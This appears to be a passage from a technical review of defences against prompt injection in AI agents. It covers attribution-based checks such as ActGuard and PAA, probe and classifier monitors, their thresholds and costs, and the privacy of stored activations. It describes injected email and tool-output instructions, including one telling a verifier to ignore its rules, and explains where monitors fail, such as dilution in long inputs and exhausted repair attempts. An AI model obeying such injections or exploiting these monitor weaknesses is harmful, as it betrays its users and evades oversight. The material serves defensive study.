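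ActGuard needs a prediction of what the agent will do in order to recognise an unusual call. A plan for the whole task predicts this poorly, because it is made before the tools return their results. On AgentDyn, whole-task plans matched the actual run only 10–16% of the time without an attack and never under attack. Predictions of the next step matched 59–72% of the time without an attack and 54–70% under attack. Wang and colleagues compared whole-task plans with the whole run and next-step predictions with a single step, so the plans were harder to get right. But a defence that enforces a whole-task plan also needs the plan to match the whole run.

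ActGuard therefore has the model predict one to three likely next tools whenever it writes a call. If the next call uses a tool that wasn't predicted, ActGuard checks the call more closely but doesn't block it for that reason alone. For example, after opening the second invoice, the agent might predict that it will open another email or finish, so a call to the email-sending tool would be unexpected.

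The software splits earlier tool outputs into passages of 80 to 180 characters and merges near-duplicates, since removing one of two copies would have little effect. It then retrieves the five passages closest in meaning to the unexpected call. For each passage $s$, it computes how much the passage favours the unexpected tool $f$ over a reference tool $r$. The reference is whichever predicted tool the model finds most likely in the full context. With $q$ for the user's request and $H$ for the history, the attribution score is

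$$\Delta(s) = \frac{1}{|f|}\log\frac{P(f\mid q,H)}{P(f\mid q,H\setminus s)} - \frac{1}{|r|}\log\frac{P(r\mid q,H)}{P(r\mid q,H\setminus s)}.$$

Here $H\setminus s$ is the history with the passage masked, and $|f|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the tool names in tokens. Dividing by length keeps long names from looking unlikely just because they have more tokens. A separate open model, Llama-3.1-8B, supplies the probabilities, so the method works even when the agent's own probabilities are hidden.

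Here is an invented example in which both tool names are one token long.

| Passage masked | Email-sending tool | Email-reading tool | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Instruction to forward the statement | 0.05 | 0.70 | log 12 + log 3.5 = 3.74 |
| Line with the amount due | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 |

The injected passage gets a high score because masking it lowers the probability of sending and raises the probability of reading. But ActGuard's threshold is zero, so both passages go to the next stage. A higher threshold would let fewer harmless passages through to that stage, but Wang and colleagues found that it also dropped malicious ones and let more attacks succeed.

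When the tool is expected, ActGuard checks the arguments instead, since an injection may have changed only one of them, such as the recipient of an email. It searches earlier outputs for the five passages that best match the arguments and sends those passages to the next stage without computing the score.

That stage is a verifier, by default GPT-5-mini. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, all earlier tool outputs, and the selected passages with the text immediately around them. Its instructions tell it to distinguish an order that takes over the task from a normal step of the task or a plain fact, such as a payment address. If it confirms an injection, the software replaces only the confirmed passages with a fixed notice. In the invoice run, this would remove the instruction but keep the 410-euro figure. The agent then writes a new call from the cleaned history, and ActGuard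 checks that call too. The software allows two such repairs per call.

With a threshold of zero, most decisions depend on the verifier. As the verifier, GPT-5-mini caught 97.4% of malicious passages, and 87.5% of the passages it flagged were malicious. GPT-4o-mini caught 98.5%, but only 69.0% of the passages it flagged were malicious. Task completion under attack was 47.5% with GPT-5-mini and 24.0% with GPT-4o-mini, while attack success rates were almost the same.

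### Results and running costs

The table gives averages over all tasks in each benchmark. The first two numeric columns show the share of user tasks completed without an attack and with one. Each cell compares the undefended agent with the agent using ActGuard.

| Benchmark and agent model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% → 68.0% | 36.6% → 59.9% | 33.9% → 0.4% |
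| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% → 48.3% | 35.4% → 47.5% | 51.1% → 2.1% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% → 26.7% | 7.7% → 26.1% | 14.1% → 2.3% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 60.0% | 67.7% → 57.5% | 5.4% → 0.0% |

ActGuard stopped nearly all attacks in every row, but its effect on ordinary work varied. DeepSeek's task completion fell by 10 points, a large loss given that only 5.4% of attacks had succeeded without a defence. The gain on Gemini is hard to attribute to ActGuard because PromptGuard 2, a filter that only removes text, also reached 26.7% there. The undefended figure of 5.0% may therefore be unusually low.

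DRIFT is a defence that plans the run in advance and restricts the agent accordingly. On AgentDojo, it came close to ActGuard, completing 57.9% of tasks under attack with a 1.9% attack success rate. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it completed only 19.1% of tasks under attack. This fits the poor record of whole-task plans, because AgentDyn's tasks require more changes to the plan along the way. Wang and colleagues didn't compare ActGuard with MELON or AttriGuard.

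The test on AgentDyn's daily-life tasks was also repeated with parts of ActGuard removed. Without the argument check, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% to 24.5%, so an attacker can do a good deal of damage with tools that the agent was expected to use. Without the probability scores, the attack success rate rose to 8.5%, and task completion fell from 52.5% to 43.0%.

All three methods need extra computation. He and colleagues measured MELON and AttriGuard on AgentDojo under one attack format.

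| Method | Seconds per task: Gemini | Llama | Agent's input tokens: Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11.5 | 14.2 | 11,924 | 22,770 |
| MELON | 16.6 | 29.5 | 11,187 | 41,800 |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 | 41.2 | 12,804 | 45,419 |

The Llama figures reflect the extra tokens expected from running the agent's model twice. On Gemini, the undefended agent used many tokens carrying out attacks, so blocking those attacks offset most of the increase. This offset would not occur on tasks without attacks. The token counts also leave out helper models, such as the one that rewrites tool outputs for AttriGuard.

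ActGuard raised the time per AgentDyn task from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds and the price-weighted token count by 26%. Computing probabilities with the local model took most of the added time. The paper labels these measurements as DeepSeek's, but the success rates beside them are GPT-4o-mini's, so it is unclear which agent the measurements came from.

### When the user's task depends on outside text

An agent often needs outside text to do what its user wants. If the user asks it to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number, the agent has to look the number up. The result influences the payment, as an injection might. Causal tests measure this influence but don't measure whether the user authorised the payment.

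Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 cases to separate influence from authority. In each case they kept the authorised action the same but moved one value it needed, such as Alice's number, from the user's request to a tool output. They scored the action with a reconstruction of CausalArmor, a defence that measures how much the request and each outside passage support a tool call by removing them one at a time.

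Moving the value made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than changing the payee to someone the user had not named. A threshold that flagged no authorised action caught only 25% of unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other. ActGuard's attribution score also measures influence, so it probably has a similar weakness, and its verifier would have to correct the resulting errors. Ahad and colleagues didn't test for this weakness.

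In tests on these cases, with 240 trials each for authorised and unauthorised calls, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its judge blocked 66% of the authorised calls it reviewed and 85% of the unauthorised ones. But AttriGuard allows a call without sending it to the judge if the second run produces exactly the same call, and this let through 138 unauthorised calls and only 70 authorised ones.

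These cases are deliberately difficult, and AttriGuard did better in complete runs. Ahad and colleagues selected 14 ordinary tasks and added outside text that conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. The agent still did what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but in none of the nine where it blocked an authorised one.

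They also found a fault in the version of AttriGuard they tested. After it blocked every call in a step, it could leave the next step's calls unchecked. Of 168 sensitive calls, 18 went unchecked this way, and two of those produced the attacker's outcome. A team that adopts such a check should also test what happens after a block.

Legitimate changes of plan raise the same difficulty. If a sentence in the second email says the invoice is in a shared folder, the agent needs a file tool it had not predicted, and masking that sentence would make the agent much less likely to call the tool. ActGuard would send the sentence to the verifier, whose instructions allow normal steps of the user's task. The agent can still change its plan if the verifier classifies the change as such a step.

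### Reviewing single actions in long tasks

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a reviewer makes the right decision about one pending action, whereas AgentDojo and AgentDyn measure whether an attack succeeds over a whole run. Its runs come from Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and average about 60 recorded events.

The benchmark has 3,112 pending actions from 479 pairs of runs, with one attacked run and one clean run in each pair. Each action would make a lasting change, send information out or deliver a result. A reviewer receives the task, everything recorded up to that point except the agent's private reasoning, and the complete action. The reviewer should block the action only if the injected content caused it and it advances the attacker's goal, so an ordinary action in an attacked run should pass.

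Liu and colleagues also propose a reviewer called PAA, which splits an action into parts such as the operation, the recipient and the amount. For each part, a language model identifies the text that supplied the value and the text that led the agent to choose it. PAA blocks the action if text an attacker could control had a substantial effect that the user's task doesn't justify, and that text either steered the decision without the authority to do so or contradicts other evidence in the run.

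The next table compares PAA with two earlier reviewers, all using Claude Sonnet 5 as the underlying model. VIGIL checks an action against the user's intent, and ARGUS requires trusted sources to support it. The figures cover only tool calls, which all three can review.

| Reviewer | Claude Code: hostile calls blocked | Claude Code: other calls blocked | Codex: hostile calls blocked | Codex: other calls blocked |
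|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | 86.9% | 7.0% | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| ARGUS | 75.4% | 48.1% | 77.8% | 20.0% |
| VIGIL | 29.7% | 20.9% | 50.4% | 28.5% |

The ARGUS results show that distrusting outside sources too broadly blocks many actions that should pass. An even simpler rule, blocking any action that relied on text an attacker could reach, would have blocked 84–100% of them.

PAA's results depend on the underlying model. With GPT-5.5, it blocked 91.4% of hostile calls and 18.5% of other calls on Claude Code. On Codex, it blocked 77.3% and 14.5%, respectively. PAA was weakest in code review, where it caught between 33% and 78% of hostile actions. Its misses often came from failing to connect a final message to a compromised report written earlier.

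Small error rates add up over a run. Liu and colleagues replayed the decisions in order on the clean runs. With Sonnet 5, PAA would have interrupted 5–7% of the runs that contained an action it could interrupt, and withheld the finished result in 8–14% of clean runs. With GPT-5.5, these figures were 11–16% and 21–38%.

One of the attacks shows a limit of looking for instructions. An agent is checking refunds when a tool response falsely states that an earlier refund never reached the customer. The agent acts on this claim and issues another refund of $3,612.59. MELON's masked run would probably find no instruction to carry out. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve factual claims, so the refund might pass its test. ActGuard's verifier has instructions to accept passages that contain only facts. PAA blocked the refund because the statement steered the agent's decision without the authority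 to do so, and the statement also conflicted with other records in the run. Steering text is harder to catch when PAA mistakes it for plain data, because PAA then blocks the action only if visible evidence contradicts the text.

The benchmark contains only attacks that succeeded, and PAA's designers also set the labels. The replay estimates where PAA would have intervened, but it doesn't show whether the agents would then have completed their tasks.

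### A verifier also reads the attacker's text

A verifier is usually another language model, and an attacker can write instructions to it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to each injection telling any safety auditor to ignore its rules and declare the text harmless. With GPT-5-mini as ActGuard's verifier, the attack success rate was 1.6% with the sentence and 2.1% without it. The rate didn't rise with Gemini as the verifier either.

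Repeating the injection to fill the five places in ActGuard's search results did not make more attacks succeed. But at high repetition the agent completed fewer tasks, because checks and repairs used up its allowed attempts. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working could exploit that.

Both tests used attacks with fixed wording. MELON stopped every fixed-wording attack in one test but failed in 82% of cases when a program searched for better wording, so the ActGuard results are weak evidence of how well it would stop a determined attacker.

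A design can limit how much of the attacker's text reaches the model that judges a call. AttriGuard's judge receives the user's request and the two versions of the call but none of the tool outputs, so an attacker can reach it only through the call's arguments. The model that rewrites the outputs does read the attacker's text. To exploit this, the search program produced instructions to leave the text unchanged, but He and colleagues report that these attacks failed.

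PAA's models need the recorded history to trace an action to its source, so they have to read any text an attacker has put there. Ordinary code checks that every passage the models quote occurs in the run, which prevents invented evidence from justifying a block, but it can't check whether the models judged the passage correctly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an injection aimed at PAA could make it miss a hostile action or block a harmless one, but they have not measured how often either would happen.

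## Thresholds, second checks and the cost of running a monitor

Verifiers such as ActGuard's and PAA call a language model for each action they review. Doing this for every tool output would be slow and expensive. A team can instead run a cheap detector on every output and give a second check only to those it flags. The savings depend mostly on how many harmless outputs the detector flags, because nearly all outputs are harmless.

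### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of injections and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows what it would flag among one million tool outputs at three attack rates.

| Attacks in the million | Attacks caught | False alarms | Second checks | Share of checks that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 | 49% |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
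| 8 (1 in 124,000) | about 8 | 10,000 | 10,008 | 0.08% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, while the number of attacks falls more than a thousandfold. If $\pi$ is the share of outputs with an injection, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are attacks is

$$P = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When one output in 10,000 is an attack, $f$ has to be about 0.0095% for half the alarms to be attacks, roughly a hundred times lower than 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless test cases without a single false alarm, and several of the detectors described so far were tested on only a few hundred.

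The true attack rate for a given agent is usually unknown. Kale and Vishwanath assume 1% in their cost estimates, and note that this is higher than estimates for web pages and close to an estimate for résumés. The last row of the table uses the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages. The rate in the invoice agent's mailbox could be anywhere in this range, or outside it if someone targets the company.

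The value of an alarm also depends on how often the agent would have obeyed an injection. Anthropic reports that single attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeed roughly 0.1% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. At that rate, the 100 attacks in the second row would produce 0.1 hijacks on average, and the team would run about 106,000 second checks for each hijack it prevented. For a small open model that obeys 9–30% of injections, it would run about 350 to 1,200 checks per prevented hijack.

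### Setting a threshold from normal traffic

A team rarely has examples of the attacks it will face, but it has plenty of ordinary tool outputs. It can run the detector on a sample of them and set the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. It can also choose the percentage based on how many second checks it can run. If it has capacity for 2,000 per million outputs, it sets the threshold so that only 0.2% score above it.

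The sample used to set the threshold has to be large. In 1,000 outputs, only 10 lie above a 1% threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 100,000 outputs, the range narrows to about 0.94–1.06%. Undetected attacks in the sample can also push the threshold too high. If 1% of the outputs are attacks and the team sets the threshold to flag 0.1%, even a detector that scores every attack above every harmless output would miss nine in ten attacks.

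Without this step, Kale and Vishwanath's version of the standard probe would send a median of 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, at the default threshold of 0.5 and in applications that the probe had trained on. At their assumed attack rate, no more than 10,000 of those could be attacks. Adding matched negatives to the training data reduces the number sent to 74,000, which cuts the checking time from about 88 hours to about 21 at one second per check.

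With a threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the two probes require about the same number of second checks. The training data still affects how often they flag unusual harmless text. At this threshold, the standard probe flags 22% of look-alikes and the newer one flags 2%. These estimates assume that the second check catches every attack it receives. If it caught 90% of them, and the first detector caught 95% of all attacks, the two together would catch 85.5%.

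A team that does have attack examples can weigh the two kinds of error directly. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, do this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is misuse by the user, not injection, but the problem of choosing a threshold is the same. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted error over several validation sets,

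$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate on set $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

In an invented example with one set of each kind, a strict threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts, misses 10% of attacks and flags 10% of the security questions, so $E$ is (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.2)/57, or 1.7%. A looser threshold flags 1.5% of ordinary prompts, misses 5% of attacks and flags 15% of the security questions. Its $E$ is 2.3%, so the strict threshold has the lower error even though it misses twice as many attacks.

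According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic accepted that its cyber classifiers would block some harmless uses in exchange for a wider safety margin, because the model's cyber capabilities had grown.

### What a two-stage monitor saves

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the savings. It describes a system at Anthropic that detects jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the system's detection rates are weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect injections. Its running costs are more relevant to injection monitors, because they depend mainly on how much traffic reaches the second stage.

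Let $c_1$ be the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ the cost of the second and $e$ the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. The average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In an early version, the first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second stage and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. With $c_2 = 1$, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, most of it from the first stage. The researchers then replaced the first stage with a linear probe on the activations of the model that writes the answer. The probe costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost falls to about 0.055, the eightfold reduction they report.

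The table compares four systems. It sets the oldest system's compute use at 100 and counts only serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five target questions.

| System | Computing cost | Production queries refused | Vulnerabilities per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
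| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Two-stage checking accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 3.5. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier (third row) had already cut compute threefold before the researchers added the first stage. The difference in the last column could be chance. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and the expected number at the previous system's rate was 1.7.

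In a shadow deployment in December 2025, the final system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. The probe sent 5.5% of queries to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of them, so only 0.05% of all queries ended in a refusal. Without the second stage, the probe would have interrupted 5.5% of queries at that threshold, which would have made it unusable.

Kramár and colleagues use a probe that accepts prompts with a low score, flags those with a very high score, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a language model. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to the language model. Sending more increased the error, because the language model also makes mistakes and the probe was right about many of the clear cases. Most of the error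 bars overlap, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

For the invoice agent, this arrangement would avoid second checks on blatant injections, but it would also let the probe stop a task on its own. Probes often flag harmless text formatted like an attack, so Anthropic's arrangement, which involves the second stage in every refusal, seems safer for agents.

### Probes and very long inputs

A threshold set on one kind of input may fail on another. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories, many close to a million tokens long. The table shows the error rates for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to classify each prompt.

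| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring token per head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

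The first probe fails because averaging dilutes a short attack. Suppose 20 hostile tokens score 5 each and harmless tokens score −1. The average is 1.4 in a 50-token message but −0.99 in a 10,000-token document, almost the same as the −1 for a document without an attack. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still add up and outweigh the attack.

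A probe that uses only the highest-scoring token in each of several learned heads avoids the dilution. But a long harmless document has more chances to contain one high-scoring token, which is why this probe flagged 7.8% of such documents. The window probe is a compromise that computes a weighted average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token has less effect. An automated search through about 2,500 designs produced a probe with similar results.

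Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. None of these fixes reliably caught attacks that had been rewritten to avoid detection. The window probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story, and Flash missed 21%.

Cunningham and colleagues have a related problem, because their probe scores every token as the model writes and one spike could stop a harmless answer. In training they average the score over 16 tokens. They also weight each position $t$ by its averaged score $z_t$:

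$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}}$$

With scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third position gets 98.7% of the weight. This weighting lets the probe give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score without a penalty, and it makes a single confident mistake dominate the loss in a harmless exchange. The same method could work for injections, since the label on the third email applies to the whole email but only one sentence in it is hostile.

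Probes that read a single token, such as those from Dong and colleagues, avoid this dilution but can still fail on long inputs, as TaskTracker did when it raised false alarms on long documents. A team should test a probe on the longest outputs its agent receives before relying on the threshold.

### Companies that run activation monitors

Google and Anthropic have each published an account of activation probes in their own products, and both accounts concern misuse. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues describe their probe and classifier as the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

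Less has been published about injection probes. Kale and Vishwanath state that Anthropic runs them on tool outputs, citing the prompt injection section of the Claude Opus 5.5 system card. An Anthropic engineering page lists probes, system prompts, classifiers and changes to training as defences around its models, but doesn't specify what the probes read. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic on "prompt injection probes" as one layer of protection for Opus 5. These sources agree that Anthropic uses such probes, but none gives their threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate.

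### Storing activations, scores and logs

A monitor that calculates a score and discards the activation needs almost no storage. A team might want to keep activations, though, to retrain the probe or investigate an alarm. For a model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per layer, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), one token takes 64 × 5,120 × 2 = 655,360 bytes. The table gives the totals for a run of 32,000 tokens with 10 replies.

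| What the team keeps | Size for one run |
|---|---|
| Every token, all layers | 21 GB |
| Every token, one layer | 328 MB |
| One token before each reply, all layers | 6.6 MB |
| One token before each reply, one layer | 102 kB |
| One score before each reply | 40 bytes |
| Text of the run, at about four bytes per token | 128 kB |

At 10,000 runs a day, the first option would produce 210 TB daily, compared with 1.3 GB for the text log. The activations an exposure probe reads take about as much space as the text log, so storage is a serious cost only for probes that need every token.

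A company that hosts its own model can often store the text instead of the activations. If it also keeps the exact model version and chat format, it can process the text again later and recover nearly the same activations. Reprocessing takes computing time, but only for the runs someone wants to examine. It also lets the team try another layer, which isn't possible if they stored activations from only one.

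### Serving, delay and retraining

The probe itself needs little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per layer. A separate language model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

That advantage depends on taking the activations from the same computation that produces the agent's reply. Software for serving language models is built to return text, so a team has to check whether its own can also pass activations to a probe. Kale and Vishwanath generated the runs with vLLM, a program for serving models quickly, then processed the prompts again in the transformers library, using small functions that copy the activations from each layer. This is fine for research, but a live monitor built this way would process the agent's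 whole context a second time before each reply.

The second check adds a more noticeable delay. If it takes one second and the first detector flags 1% of outputs, the average delay is 10 milliseconds per output, but a user whose run has a flagged output waits the full second. The standard probe flags about 31% of outputs at its default threshold, which would add about three seconds to a run with 10 tool outputs. Checks that run the agent's model again, such as MELON and AttriGuard, add more delay. A team can avoid the delay by letting the agent keep reading and searching while the second check runs, and holding only calls that send something out or change data.

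Each probe is trained for one model. A new version may have different layers, and even if the layers match, further training can change what the numbers in an activation represent. The team then has to collect new activations, retrain the probe, and choose the layer and threshold again. Kale and Vishwanath needed about 170 hours on a GH200, an Nvidia data-centre processor, to collect runs and activations for six models, or roughly 28 hours per model. Training and analysis took another 40 hours on ordinary processors. The computing cost of an update is therefore modest, and writing harmless look-alikes, repairing software and checking the results probably cost more. Two of the six models needed fixes to the code that reads their tool calls, and another could only process one prompt at a time.

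Existing detectors can reduce the labelling work. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on a text classifier's scores instead of the original labels and got similar performance with about a quarter of the available examples. Extra tuning may help little. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points, and picking the best one on validation data lowered the weighted error by an average of 0.8 percentage points. By comparison, the gap between the best design and a simple averaging probe was 3.9 points.

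A text filter or log detector can stay in place when the model changes, since its input is still text. But it needs retesting, because the new agent may phrase its reasoning differently or use its tools in a different order.

### Who handles the alarms

A person could do the second check, but the number of alarms makes this difficult. If one output in 10,000 is an attack, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each of the 10,094 alarms would need about 336 hours to find 95 attacks. After a hundred harmless alarms in a row, the reviewer may well dismiss the next one without reading it.

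Anthropic's *The ways we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports something similar for Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to ask the user's permission before each action. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each as the requests increased. This decline in attention is a problem for any monitor that relies on people, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions were presumably fine. Anthropic has since introduced Auto Mode, which approves safer actions automatically so that users get fewer requests. The company notes that some attacks will still get through, as with any probabilistic defence.

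Claude also asks the user for confirmation before acting when Anthropic's extra classifiers flag a suspected injection in a computer-use screenshot. For the invoice agent, a useful request would include the outside address, the bank statement and the fact that the address came from the third email. With only a general warning about suspicious content, the user would be more likely to approve the action without checking it.

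Teams can also handle alarms differently depending on what the agent is about to do. They can log an alarm for later review if the agent is about to open another invoice, but an alarm before it sends a file outside the company justifies an automated check and, if that is inconclusive, human review.

### Which monitor suits which team

A model's developer is best placed to use activations because it controls the weights and the serving software, and can spread the cost of a new probe over all its customers. It also receives the tool calls and outputs as text. But the customer's software runs the tools, and the developer usually can't tell whether an address belongs to the customer's accountant, so the customer is better placed to check recipients and permissions.

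A company that hosts an open model can use every method described so far, but it has to build and maintain them itself. Tool-call logs and simple rules for outgoing calls are the natural starting point because they keep working when the model changes. A probe makes sense if the agent reads a lot of outside text, the serving software exposes activations and the company rarely changes models. For a service with a few thousand tool outputs a day, it may be cheaper to have a small language model check each one than to maintain a probe.

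A customer of a closed model can't read its activations. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, recommends screening each tool output with a lightweight model before Claude acts on it, running tools in isolated environments, and withholding secrets that the agent doesn't need. It also suggests labelling each piece of content with its source, such as the body of an email from an unknown sender, and regularly analysing outputs for signs of a successful injection.

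The customer's tool-call log is the best record for that analysis. A customer could also run the text of each step through a small open model and probe its activations, as Dong and colleagues did with runs from other models. But that requires hosting the small model, and a customer who does so could just as well prompt the model for a verdict or train it to give one.

### Using activations and tool calls together

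A probe can raise an alarm when the agent reads the third email, and a check on tool calls can raise one when the agent tries to send the statement. There are two simple ways to combine the two alarms. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are attacks, at 1 in 10,000 |
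|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Alarm if either fires | 99.75% | 1.99% | 0.5% |
| Alarm only if both fire | 90.25% | 0.01% | 47% |

Raising an alarm only when both the probe and the tool-call log check trigger would keep false alarms manageable when attacks are rare, but it would miss about one attack in ten. The two detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual but legitimate request from an accountant could trigger both. An injection that the model doesn't follow should trigger only the probe, so requiring both would also remove alarms for attacks that failed.

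There is some evidence that activations complement other signals. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a text classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two text classifiers. A weighted average of the probe and classifier also let through fewer jailbreaks than either alone. Chauhan and Revankar's prototype for detecting stolen credentials did better with a probe and output monitors together than with either alone, but the prototype doesn't inspect the arguments of tool calls.

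Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 come closer to the combination of interest here. Cherny, quoted by ClawSouls, credits the model's own resistance, injection probes and Auto Mode in Claude Code together for an attack success rate of about zero. The quote doesn't separate their contributions, so the probes might have stopped most of the remaining attacks or almost none.

A staged design could combine the signals with less overhead. The software runs the probe on every tool output and, after an alarm, applies a slower check to all later outgoing calls in that run. The alarm has to stay active because some agents act on an injection many steps after reading it. In a harmless run with 10 tool outputs and a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one alarm is 9.6% if the errors are independent. A check like ActGuard's, which added about 52 seconds per task in one test, would then slow roughly one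 harmless run in ten. However, the slower check never runs on an attack that the probe misses. Simple rules that cover every outgoing call, such as a list of approved recipients, would still apply to those attacks and add almost no delay.

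## Privacy of stored activations and tool-call logs

The software has to store an alarm to keep it active until the end of a run, and anyone who investigates the alarm later needs the record of what triggered it. That record contains other people's correspondence. The table shows what an outsider could learn from each item a monitor might keep about the hijacked invoice run.

| Stored item | What an outsider could learn from it |
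|---|---|
| Full log | The text of the three emails, the senders' names and account numbers, the September bank statement, the injected instruction and the attacker's address |
| Log without names, addresses and account numbers | The user's request, the order and times of the calls, the amounts, and the fact that a statement left the company |
| Activations at every token | Most of the text in the full log, for someone who also has the model |
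| One activation before a reply | Probably the subject of the text, and perhaps a few of its words |
| One score | That the agent probably read an injection just after 09:14:11, and whose agent it was |

### People who never used the agent

Unlike the user, the three people who sent invoices didn't choose to work with an agent, and they probably don't know that a log now contains their names, account numbers and prices. The log also includes the bank statement, which lists everyone the user paid in September. If one payment went to a clinic, a reader of the log learns something about the user's health. The agent would never have opened the statement in a normal run, so the log of an attack can be more sensitive than the log of a normal run.

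Wang and colleagues survey agent records, which they say can include retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory operations and messages between agents. They list privacy-aware auditing as an open problem.

Storing only detection scores can still harm people. When attacks are rare, a team that stores alarms with the senders' addresses creates a list of suspected attackers, nearly all of whom did nothing wrong.

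### Why activations are not anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. A monitor normally stores an activation with a run number that can be traced to a user, so the activation is personal data even if nobody can turn it back into words. Removing the run number helps only if the text can't be recovered from the activation.

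Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the vector identifies the text in principle. If $r(s)$ is the last token's activation for a text $s$, then for almost every setting of the model's weights,

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s) \neq r(s').$$

Two different texts never produce the same activation. A test on real models also found no matches among the activations of 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs.

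von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the proof and ran similar checks on Llama-3 and Qwen models. He found no matches at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits per number. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number, mostly in the deeper layers. Storing activations at low precision is therefore a poor way to make them anonymous, since nearly every text keeps its own vector.

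The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. On Llama-3.1-8B, an activation vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model has about 128,000 different tokens, so one token can carry up to 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible vectors, so some texts must share a vector. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, so this limit does little to protect a real email whose activation is stored.

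### How much text researchers have recovered

A vector can be unique and still be hard to decode. What an attacker can recover depends on what else they have.

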